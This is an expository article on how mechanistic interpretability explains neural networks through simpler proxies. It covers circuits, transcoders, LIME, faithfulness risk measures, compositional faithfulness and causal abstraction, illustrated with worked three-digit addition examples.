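# Interpreting a neural network through a simpler proxy: what the mapping is and when it is faithful

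## What is mapped to what, and why work through a proxy?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers examine the network's internal parts and change them to see what happens. They rarely explain the network in its raw form, and instead find or build something simpler to explain, such as a small piece of the network or a short algorithm. The network under study is the *target model* (or target), and the simpler object that stands in for it is the *proxy*. An explanation of the proxy tells us something about the target only if the two match in the right respects. Most of the difficulty is in stating what those respects are and checking that the two match in them.

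### Why knowing every weight does not help much

A neural network computes its output in a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called *weights*, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are its *activations*. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every activation for any input, and that calculation is, in a thin sense, an explanation of the output. For a large model, though, it has billions of steps, too many for a person to follow.

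Programmers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so nobody designs the steps by which the network computes its output. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook trace the opacity of neural networks to this learned structure. During training, components take on specialised roles that the programmers usually did not anticipate, and the finished network has no list of these roles.

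Most of the targets in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets out how they compute. A transformer represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running total that every later component reads from and adds to. Each layer $\ell$ has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If we leave out some rescaling steps, the layer updates the stream $h$ like this:

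$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention module contains several *heads*, and each head computes how much weight every token should give to other positions, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which expands the vector into a much longer one, applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and projects the result back down to $d$ numbers. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's *neurons*.

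If we unroll these equations, the final residual stream is the initial vector plus the sum of what each component wrote into it. This lets researchers describe one component's contribution separately. But each contribution depends on all the earlier ones through nonlinear functions, so removing one component also changes the contributions of later ones.

The individual neuron is often the wrong unit for interpreting a network, because many neurons don't stand for one thing. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe widespread *polysemantic* neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations.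 Barez and colleagues consider the superposition hypothesis unproven and cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the features don't outnumber the neurons.

### Interpretation as a map

The problem is that we can't understand the explanation we already have. On this view, an interpretation maps that explanation to one that people can understand.

The target is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to outputs. Its *behaviour* is what it does on a stated task and a stated distribution of inputs, for example how it completes one-digit addition problems. The proxy is a simpler object $g$. The *interpretation map* is the rule that assigns $g$ to $f$ and specifies which parts of $g$ correspond to which parts of $f$. Without that correspondence, we can compare only their outputs. The proxy has *behavioural faithfulness* if $g(x)$ agrees with $f(x)$ on the inputs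 in question. It has *mechanistic faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also agree with the target's.

Proxies take very different forms, and the most literal is a *circuit*, a piece of the target network itself. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, made up of some of the components and the connections that carry information between them. A well-known example consists of two attention heads that together continue repeated text. Suppose "Ada Brill" occurs early in a passage and "Ada" appears again later. The first head has already marked the position of "Brill" with the information that "Ada" came just before it. At the later "Ada", the second head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of the token there, "Brill". The explanation leaves out every other component of the network.

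A second option is to train the proxy. A *transcoder* is a network that learns to reproduce the output of one of the target's layers from that layer's input, using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a single feature, unlike the neurons it replaces. Swapping transcoders in for the target's MLP layers gives a *replacement model*, which reproduces the target only approximately. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method uses transcoders that span several layers, then graphs which features influenced which on a single prompt. The graph is a proxy for the replacement model, which is itself a proxy for the original, so an error at either step can lead to a wrong conclusion about the original.

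Researchers can also write the proxy by hand, as an algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses ordinary base-10 addition as the proxy, and claims that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses this algorithm to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. To make the claim precise, the paper represents both the algorithm and the network as *causal models*, in which the value of each variable follows from the values of the variables before it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) similarly defines an algorithm as a directed acyclic graph of deterministic steps. If the task is a function $T$ from inputs to outputs, the algorithm's result $f_A(x)$ must equal $T(x)$ in normal operation. Many different graphs can meet this condition for the same task.

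Finally, the proxy can be a description in words. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays close to zero otherwise. In their example, turning the neuron up or down also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. "This neuron represents blue" is then a reasonable proxy for it. A sentence doesn't compute anything, so to check it, someone has to turn it into predictions about activations and outputs. Their survey also cites work suggesting that some of a network's internal computations may have no faithful description in human language.

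Researchers often combine these forms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to do this. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that replicates the behaviour and then work out what the circuit does, which again involves two successive maps, from network to circuit and from circuit to algorithm. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with candidate algorithms and search the network's activations for where each might be implemented.

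### An example: adding three digits

A very small case is enough to show why the choice of proxy matters. It comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger and colleagues. A network takes three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs their sum. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and we can suppose that the network gets all of them right. Here are two proxies for it:

- Proxy 1 computes $s = a + b$, and then outputs $s + c$.
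- Proxy 2 computes $t = b + c$, and then outputs $a + t$.

On the input (2, 3, 4), Proxy 1 computes 5 and then 9, while Proxy 2 computes 7 and then 9. Both give the correct output on all 1,000 inputs, so both are behaviourally faithful to the network, and further testing on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. But they are different hypotheses about what happens inside the network. If Proxy 1 is right, some part of the network carries the value of $a + b$ and the rest of the computation uses it.

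Geiger and colleagues took the first proxy as their hypothesis, because a person might well add the numbers in that order. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the same kind of question in a real language model, GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It considers five states that a layer of the model might be in. The model might still have all three numbers separate, it might have summed all of them, or it might have summed only one of the three possible pairs. Framing the hypotheses layer by layer makes sense because a network may spread its adding over several layers.

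To tell Proxy 1 from Proxy 2, we have to interfere with the computation. An *intervention* fixes some part of a system at a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. If we run Proxy 1 on the input (2, 3, 4) and set $s$ to 10, the output becomes 14. Proxy 2 has no $s$ to set, and if we set its $t$ to 10, the output becomes 12. To run the same experiment on the network, we have to guess which activations carry the partial sum. Researchers usually take the new value from a run on another input (an *interchange intervention*) so that they don't have to invent one.

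An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other input. If the behaviour persists, the component was probably not needed for it, although another component may have compensated. Zero is the simplest choice, but *The Hittite problem* (Arora, 2023) points out that we don't know what a vector of zeros represents in the network, which may well encode "no information" as some other vector. A drop in performance could then come from the strange activation rather than the loss of the component. Arora traces the method to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who zeroed out internal layers of a language model to get an early idea of what its activations meant in terms of its vocabulary.

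### From surrogate models to internal steps

Researchers were building stand-ins for neural networks before mechanistic interpretability existed. In *model distillation*, they train one model to reproduce the predictions of another. To distil a network into a decision tree, for instance, they generate inputs, record the network's outputs and fit the tree to the pairs. They can generate as many pairs as they like, so the tree can become very accurate. But for a useful network the tree also tends to become very large, and a huge tree isn't much easier to read than the network.

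Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating the whole model. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. For an input $x$ it searches a family of simple models for the $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$U_x(g) + C(g)$$

Here $U_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier on inputs near $x$, and $C(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For a text classifier, LIME deletes random words from the document, records how the classifier's prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives the most weight to squared errors on documents close to the original, and the linear model may use at most $K$ words.

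A proxy can be very useful for finding problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and that a linear proxy may fail even close to $x$ if the classifier is nonlinear enough there.

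Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, saw that limit as an objection to the whole approach. She argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. If a proxy disagrees with the model in 10% of cases and users can't tell which, they can't rely on it in any particular case.

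Rudin's further objection is harder to answer. A proxy can match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a proxy that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well while misrepresenting how the model computes them. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She recommends dropping the black box, because a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately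 as COMPAS does.

Only part of this carries over to mechanistic proxies. The claim that perfect faithfulness makes the original redundant holds for the three-digit network, which $a + b + c$ can replace. It has less force for a language model, because Rudin's evidence that simple models do as well as complex ones comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, and nobody has a readable model that can replace a language model across everything it does. Omitting detail also doesn't make a proxy wrong about what it keeps. Proxy 1, for example, leaves out which neurons carry $a + b$. The 90% argument applies in full to any proxy that matches its target only most of the time.

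The race example also applies here, and Proxy 2 has the same defect if the network computes $a + b$ first. Mechanistic interpretability researchers accept this objection and ask for more than matching outputs. If they have the weights, they can compare a proxy's intermediate steps with the target's and intervene on both. Outsiders never had that kind of access to COMPAS.

Kästner and Crook argue for studying a model's internals using the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method like LIME could highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the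 mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook want researchers to borrow *decomposition* and *localisation* from biology. Decomposition breaks a capacity into sub-functions, and localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. They admit that this may take far more time and labour than running an off-the-shelf explanation method.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that, even without access to a network's internals, approximate explanations can give justified understanding, provided that researchers define their limits and test their reliability. That seems fair for the newsgroup classifier, where a rough local proxy was enough to expose a broken dataset. But the argument doesn't help us choose between Proxy 1 and Proxy 2, because both are exact.

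Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They make the stronger claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, so the question of how well an explanation fits a model is well defined (they call this fit *explanatory faithfulness*). They also require that an explanation be falsifiable. The hypothesis that the network forms $a + b$ is falsifiable because we can overwrite the activations that supposedly carry the sum. If the output doesn't change by the amount that Proxy 1 predicts, either the proxy is wrong or we have looked for the sum in the wrong place.

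## What must an interpretation specify before it can be judged?

In the three-digit example, Proxy 1 and Proxy 2 do equally well when we judge them by their outputs, but one can do better than the other when we intervene on the network. So we can't say whether a proxy is faithful until we specify what it has to get right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls faithfulness an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. It shows that established criteria require different things of an explanation even when they all concern only behaviour.

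*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should begin by stating explicitly what they want to estimate. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of tests, still found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that interpretability needs the kind of statistical discipline that neuroscience adopted after such results.

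### Questions, candidates and a measure of error

On this account, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the target. Before judging one, researchers have to choose:

- a set of questions about the target, with a distribution $\mu$ that sets how much each question counts. Some questions concern normal operation ("What does the network output on (2, 3, 4)?") and others concern interventions ("What would it output if we set this activation to 10?").
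- a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible proxies, for example all circuits in the network or all linear models.
- an error measure $D$, which says how far the proxy's answer is from the target's.

The *risk* of a proxy $g$ for a target $f$ is then

$$L_\mu(g) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(q(f),\, S_g(q))\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the distribution $\mu$. We find the target's answer, $q(f)$, by running the network on the inputs that make up the behaviour, with an intervention if the question includes one. $S_g(q)$ is the proxy's answer to the same question. $D$ is never negative, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions, so the risk is the proxy's average error. The best proxy in the class has the lowest risk.

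As an invented example, suppose a network adds three digits by computing $a + b$ first, but its output is 2 too low whenever the total is above 20. We have two candidate proxies. Proxy 1 also computes $a + b$ first, but it always adds correctly. Proxy 3 reproduces the network's flaw by subtracting 2 when the total is above 20, but it computes $b + c$ first and then adds $a$. We measure error as the absolute difference between the proxy's answer and the network's.

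| Question | Network | Proxy 1 (error) | Proxy 3 (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on (2, 3, 4) | 9 | 9 (0) | 9 (0) |
| Output on (9, 8, 7) | 22 | 24 (2) | 22 (0) |
| Output on (2, 3, 4) with $a+b$ set to 10 | 14 | 14 (0) | 9 (5) |
| Output on (1, 1, 5) with $a+b$ set to 4 | 9 | 9 (0) | 7 (2) |

Proxy 3 contains nothing that corresponds to $a + b$, so the interventions don't change its answers. *The Dead Salmons* uses the same convention in an example where intervening on a component outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

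If we ask only the first two questions and count them equally, the risk is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 2) = 1$ for Proxy 1 and 0 for Proxy 3, so Proxy 3 is better. If we count all four equally, we get

$$L(\text{Proxy 1}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0+2+0+0) = 0.5, \qquad L(\text{Proxy 3}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0+0+5+2) = 1.75$$

and now Proxy 1 is better, although neither the network nor the proxies have changed. More generally, if the two interventions share a total weight of $w$ and the two ordinary questions share the rest, the risks are $1 - w$ and $3.5w$. Proxy 1 wins whenever $w$ is more than 2/9.

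The error measure can change the ranking too. If we only mark each answer right or wrong, Proxy 1's risk becomes $0.5(1-w)$ and Proxy 3's becomes $w$, so Proxy 1 has the lower risk only if $w$ is more than 1/3. At $w = 0.3$, Proxy 3 therefore has the lower risk (0.30 against 0.35), although Proxy 1 has the lower risk when we measure the size of the errors (0.70 against 1.05).

Once researchers have fixed all three choices, the network determines which proxy is best. The choices depend on what the explanation is for. Describing a network's normal operation doesn't require questions about interventions, but controlling it does. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that researchers can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation. It proposes that they disclose their choices, so that readers can see, for example, that they compared only a few candidate proxies. Disclosure doesn't prevent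 bad choices, but it lets critics redo the comparison with other questions. The paper says the scheme isn't meant for exploratory work or for studies of how well people understand an explanation.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues, in terms of causal inference, that researchers should state which quantity they want to estimate, which interventions they consider, and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence.

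A proxy that does well on one kind of question may not do well on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models that researchers study in place of closed ones, whose internals they can't inspect. Neither similar predictions nor similar mechanisms guaranteed similar *attributions*, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The paper recommends checking a proxy at the level of analysis for which researchers plan to use it.

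### Familiar scores as special cases

Many scores in the field are risks of this kind, but researchers leave the choices implicit. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. To turn probe accuracy into a risk, we take linear maps as the class, a classification loss as the error measure, and questions about normal operation only. These questions involve no interventions, so a high score shows that the property can be read off the activations, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons* lists this mismatch between the quantity researchers measure and the one their claim is about as a separate kind of failure.

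For *circuit faithfulness*, the class contains subgraphs of the network. To get a circuit's answer, we ablate every component outside it and run what is left. The usual error measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full network's output probabilities $P$ and the circuit's probabilities $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree. As an invented example, if the network gives "Brill" a probability of 0.8, the circuit gives it 0.6, and the same other token takes the rest in both cases, the divergence is about 0.09.

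*The Dead Salmons* fits circuits into the formula in two different ways. Its main text counts the ablations among the questions, which would mean that different circuits are tested on different questions. Its worked example treats ablation as part of how a circuit produces its answer. The second reading seems better because every candidate circuit is then tested on the same question, which is what the intact network outputs on normal inputs. On that reading, the score doesn't test whether the circuit predicts the effect of an intervention on the network, even though computing it involves a lot of ablation.

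LIME also fits, although its questions are all about the neighbourhood of a single input. The table lists these scores along with interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions whose results a proposed algorithm predicts correctly.

| Score | Questions | Admissible proxies | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs on altered copies of one input, with closer copies counting more | Linear models with at most $K$ words | Squared difference |
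| Probe accuracy | A property of the input, given the activations | Linear classifiers | Classification loss |
| Circuit faithfulness | Outputs on normal inputs | Subgraphs, with the rest of the network ablated | KL divergence |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | Outputs after interchange interventions, all counted equally | Ways to match an algorithm's variables to activations | Right or wrong |

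Even the best proxy in a class may be poor. The *residual risk* of a class is the lowest risk that any of its members achieves:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(g)$$

In the invented example with four equally weighted questions, the residual risk is 0.5, which is the risk of Proxy 1, the best we have. If we add a fourth proxy that computes $a + b$ first and also subtracts 2 from totals above 20, the residual risk falls to zero. A high residual risk means that we need a different kind of proxy, because searching further within the same class cannot lower it. *The Dead Salmons* suggests approaching the dispute over whether networks represent features as directions by estimating the residual risk of linear features.

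In practice, researchers can only estimate a risk. They sample some questions, run the network on a limited number of inputs, and average the errors. If they don't find the best proxy in the class, they will overestimate the residual risk. Even when the residual risk is zero, more than one proxy may achieve it. Whether the proxy is unique is a separate question, called identifiability.

### Close to the network, far from the task

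A low error can still hide the thing a researcher wanted to explain. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict a number, and measured how well a linear model could imitate them. If $g$ is the linear model that comes closest to the network $f$ in squared error, the *linearity score* is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means the linear model reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. Since $g$ is the best linear proxy, $1 - \lambda(f)$ is the residual risk of linear proxies, with squared error divided by the variance of the network's outputs.

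For each dataset, Eshbaugh compared a neural network, a linear *baseline* fitted directly to the data, and a linear *surrogate* fitted to the network's outputs. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of variation in the true values that a model's predictions account for.

| Dataset | $\lambda(f)$ | Network | Linear baseline | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | about −0.01 | about −0.01 |
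| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The synthetic data followed the curve $y = x \sin x$ with some noise. The network learned this curve almost perfectly. No straight line comes close to it, and the linearity score correctly shows that a linear proxy is useless here.

In the insurance example, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted actual costs less accurately than both the network and the baseline, which was not trained on the network's outputs. The 8% that the surrogate missed contained whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

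We should expect any linear surrogate to lose the network's advantage over the baseline, because the baseline is already the best linear fit to its training data. The surrogate's fall to 0.11 below the baseline is more surprising, and Eshbaugh neither explains the size of that drop nor reports the spread over repeated runs for this dataset. Even so, squared distance from the network's outputs is a reasonable error measure if we want to know roughly what the network will predict. To understand why it predicts costs better than a linear model, we need a measure that compares how well the surrogate and the network do on the task, and by that measure they are 0.20 apart.

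Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network and the surrogate on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. In the middle range, $\lambda$ was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the low-income group, $\lambda$ dropped to 0.289. In the high-income group, $\lambda$ was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's, because the network's own error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. The surrogate was equally close to the network in the middle and high-income groups, even though it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the first and more accurately in the second. Its greater accuracy in the high-income group doesn't make it a better proxy, since a faithful proxy would have reproduced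 the network's mistakes.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* works through such choices for adverse action notices, the legal notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse credit. It examines whether a criterion of faithfulness suits the notice's form, institutional requirements and purposes, and recommends that researchers publish their specification with the reasons for it.

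### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Eshbaugh's surrogates are all black boxes in the sense that they have no steps to compare with the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use such a comparison to distinguish explanatory faithfulness, their name for mechanistic faithfulness, from behavioural faithfulness. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to a model over a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ it gives closely match the model's activations $x_i$ at each layer $i$.

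On the input (2, 3, 4), the invented network has the value 5 at its intermediate step and Proxy 3 has 7, so Proxy 3 fails this test even though its output is right. In terms of the risk formula, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have added questions about every layer but haven't fixed the error measure, since they acknowledge that "closely" could mean many things. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that we also need a metric to define precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a closer match than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

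The definition only compares activations on ordinary inputs, so a proxy can satisfy it without describing how the network gets its answer. For example, a network could carry $a + b$ in activations that no later layer reads, and a proxy that computes $a + b$ would still match them. Elsewhere in the same work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that the causal structure of the explanation be faithful to the model's at every stage, which requires interventions to test.

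They also set four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic at all:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network's own output probabilities. It doesn't try to explain a larger software system that adds prompts, tools or several models.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but it fails because there is no aether.
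- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but has no steps. Likewise, we can say that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated, but a mechanistic account would describe how its atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible result would show that it is wrong.

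These conditions rule out some proxies but don't rank the rest. The linear surrogate of the insurance network fails the third condition regardless of its linearity score. The second condition is the hardest to apply because nobody has a direct test for whether a feature in a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with the *no miracles argument* from the philosophy of science. They argue that it would be a miracle for neural networks to predict new data so well if their internal representations didn't at least roughly correspond to things in the world. This gives us reason to believe there is real structure to find, but much weaker reason to believe that any particular feature in a researcher's explanation is part of it.

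Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each model contains an explanation, and they call its idealised form the *ur-explanation*. *The Dead Salmons* denies that a network has a single correct explanation. These positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, and even someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

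### Two routes to the same explanation

Comparing a proxy with its target layer by layer assumes that layers are sensible units. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, because a computation that takes several layers in one network might take one in another, and researchers have found circuits that cross layers. The paper therefore lets the researcher choose how to divide the network into parts, and defines when an explanation of those parts is consistent.

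We can explain a part of a network by its place in the structure, such as which parts feed into it and which parts it feeds. We can also ignore its place, work out which function it computes, and describe that behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues require both methods to give the same explanation. Mathematicians draw such requirements as diagrams of arrows, and a diagram *commutes* if every path between the same two points gives the same result.

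In symbols, let $S$ be the parts and their wiring, $C$ the functions that the parts compute, and $H$ a collection of terms that people can understand. There are three maps between them:

- $\cdot: S \to C$ takes each part to the function it computes.
- $I_S: S \to H$ explains a part from the structure.
- $I_C: C \to H$ explains a function from its behaviour.

The diagram commutes if

$$I_S = I_C \circ [[\cdot]]$$

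so that $I_S(p) = I_C(p)$ for every part $p$. The map $\cdot$ also respects the wiring: if one part feeds another, the function of the pair is the second function applied to the result of the first. That is why explanations of the parts can add up to an explanation of the whole. Gauderis and colleagues take the basic definition from *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), and accept that in practice an interpretation will usually leave some parts unexplained.

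Without this condition, we may look only at behaviour and give the same explanation to two parts that work differently inside. Or we may look only at structure, labelling parts by where they sit without checking what they do, and so give different labels to two parts with the same function.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies pictures by animal and by colour. The model has learned separate functions for the two judgements, but the animal part and the colour part both read from a shared intermediate step, so the wiring suggests that the judgements are entangled. Redrawing the wiring so that the colour part reads only its own input leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and makes it possible to explain each part simply.

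Commuting isn't enough by itself. We could explain every part as "a mathematical function", and the two routes would always agree. To rule this out, Gauderis and colleagues add *compositional faithfulness*: the explanation of each part must be detailed enough to rebuild what the part does. Formally, there has to be a reconstruction map $I_C^*: H \to C$, from explanations back to functions, such that for every part $p$

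$$d\big([[p]],\; I_C^*(I_S(p))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two functions and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance that the researcher accepts.

Suppose one part of a network computes $0.98(a + b) + 0.1$ and our explanation is "it adds the first two digits". The natural reconstruction is $a + b$. If $d$ is the largest difference between the reconstruction and the network's computation over all pairs of digits, then $d = 0.26$, which occurs when both digits are 9. The explanation therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.3 but not 0.2. The explanation "a mathematical function" fails at any reasonable tolerance because it doesn't tell us which function to rebuild.

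Compositional faithfulness is stricter than low risk in one respect, because it has to hold for every part that the explanation covers. Risk is an average, so a proxy can be badly wrong about one part and still score well if it is right about the others. Gauderis and colleagues say that compositional faithfulness therefore includes both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, because someone who can rebuild every part can rebuild the whole. That is certainly true if the tolerance is zero, but with a positive tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass through the network. If the next part multiplies its input by 10, the difference of 0.26 becomes 2.6. A researcher who cares about the final output should therefore check that as well.

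Existing methods differ in whether they aim to match a network's individual components or only its overall behaviour. In Gauderis and colleagues' comparison, transcoders have to match the original network component by component, so they can't capture a regularity that spans several components. The attribution graphs that circuit tracing produces have to match only the model's overall behaviour. They can reveal patterns that cross layers, but a piece of the graph may not correspond to any particular component of the original, so a claim about a component needs further justification.

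Researchers must also choose the inputs on which to compute the distance $d$, and the choice depends on what they want to learn. If they use only naturally occurring inputs, they learn whether the explanation fits the network's normal operation. To learn whether the explanation gets the causes right, they have to include the inputs that a part of the network would receive under an intervention.

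## When does a proxy compute in the same way as the target?

A proxy computes in the same way as its target if the two respond alike when we change corresponding steps. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to neural networks. The paper builds on a 2017 definition by Rubenstein and colleagues of when two causal models describe the same system, and on *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which distinguishes several looser and stricter versions of that definition. Researchers have also applied the theory to the weather and the brain, but it suits neural networks unusually well because we can measure and change every activation exactly.

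### Two causal models and two maps

In a causal model, each variable has a range of possible values and a *mechanism*, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Proxy 1 has five variables: the digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, the partial sum $s$, and the output $o$. Two of its mechanisms are $s = a + b$ and $o = s + c$. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the mechanisms. *Solving* a model means finding values that satisfy all the mechanisms at once, which for an ordinary network means running it.

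An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables. To compare a target $M$ with a proxy $M^*$, we need two maps:

- $\tau$, the *alignment map*, translates a complete state of the target into a complete state of the proxy.
- $\omega$ translates an intervention on the target into an intervention on the proxy.

The proxy is an *exact transformation* of the target if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

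$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the target, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the proxy. The two results have to be the same.

Suppose a network has activations $u = 2(a+b)$ and $v = c$, and outputs $u/2 + v$. The alignment map sets $s = u/2$, and $\omega$ turns "set $u$ to 20" into "set $s$ to 10". On the input (2, 3, 4), setting $u$ to 20 makes the network output 14, and the alignment map translates this state to $s = 10$ and $o = 14$. Setting $s$ to 10 in Proxy 1 on the same input gives the same values.

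The strength of the test depends on which interventions $\omega$ covers. If it covers only the choice of input, we are comparing ordinary runs again, which can't show whether the network uses a value it carries. Beckers and Halpern's strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, rules this out. As *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates it, the translated interventions must include every possible intervention on the proxy.

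Constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the proxy to have its own group of target variables, with no overlap between groups. We must be able to work out the value of $s$, for instance, from the activations in its group alone. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that a looser version without this requirement would still imply separate groups under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples, so requiring separate groups is a real restriction.

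Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some of the target's variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the proxy doesn't distinguish. They illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three neurons,

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

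and outputs half their sum. They ignore $y_3$, group $y_1$ with $y_2$, and merge the values of the pair into a yes-or-no variable for whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The resulting proxy outputs $x_1$ if the answer is yes and $x_2$ if it is no.

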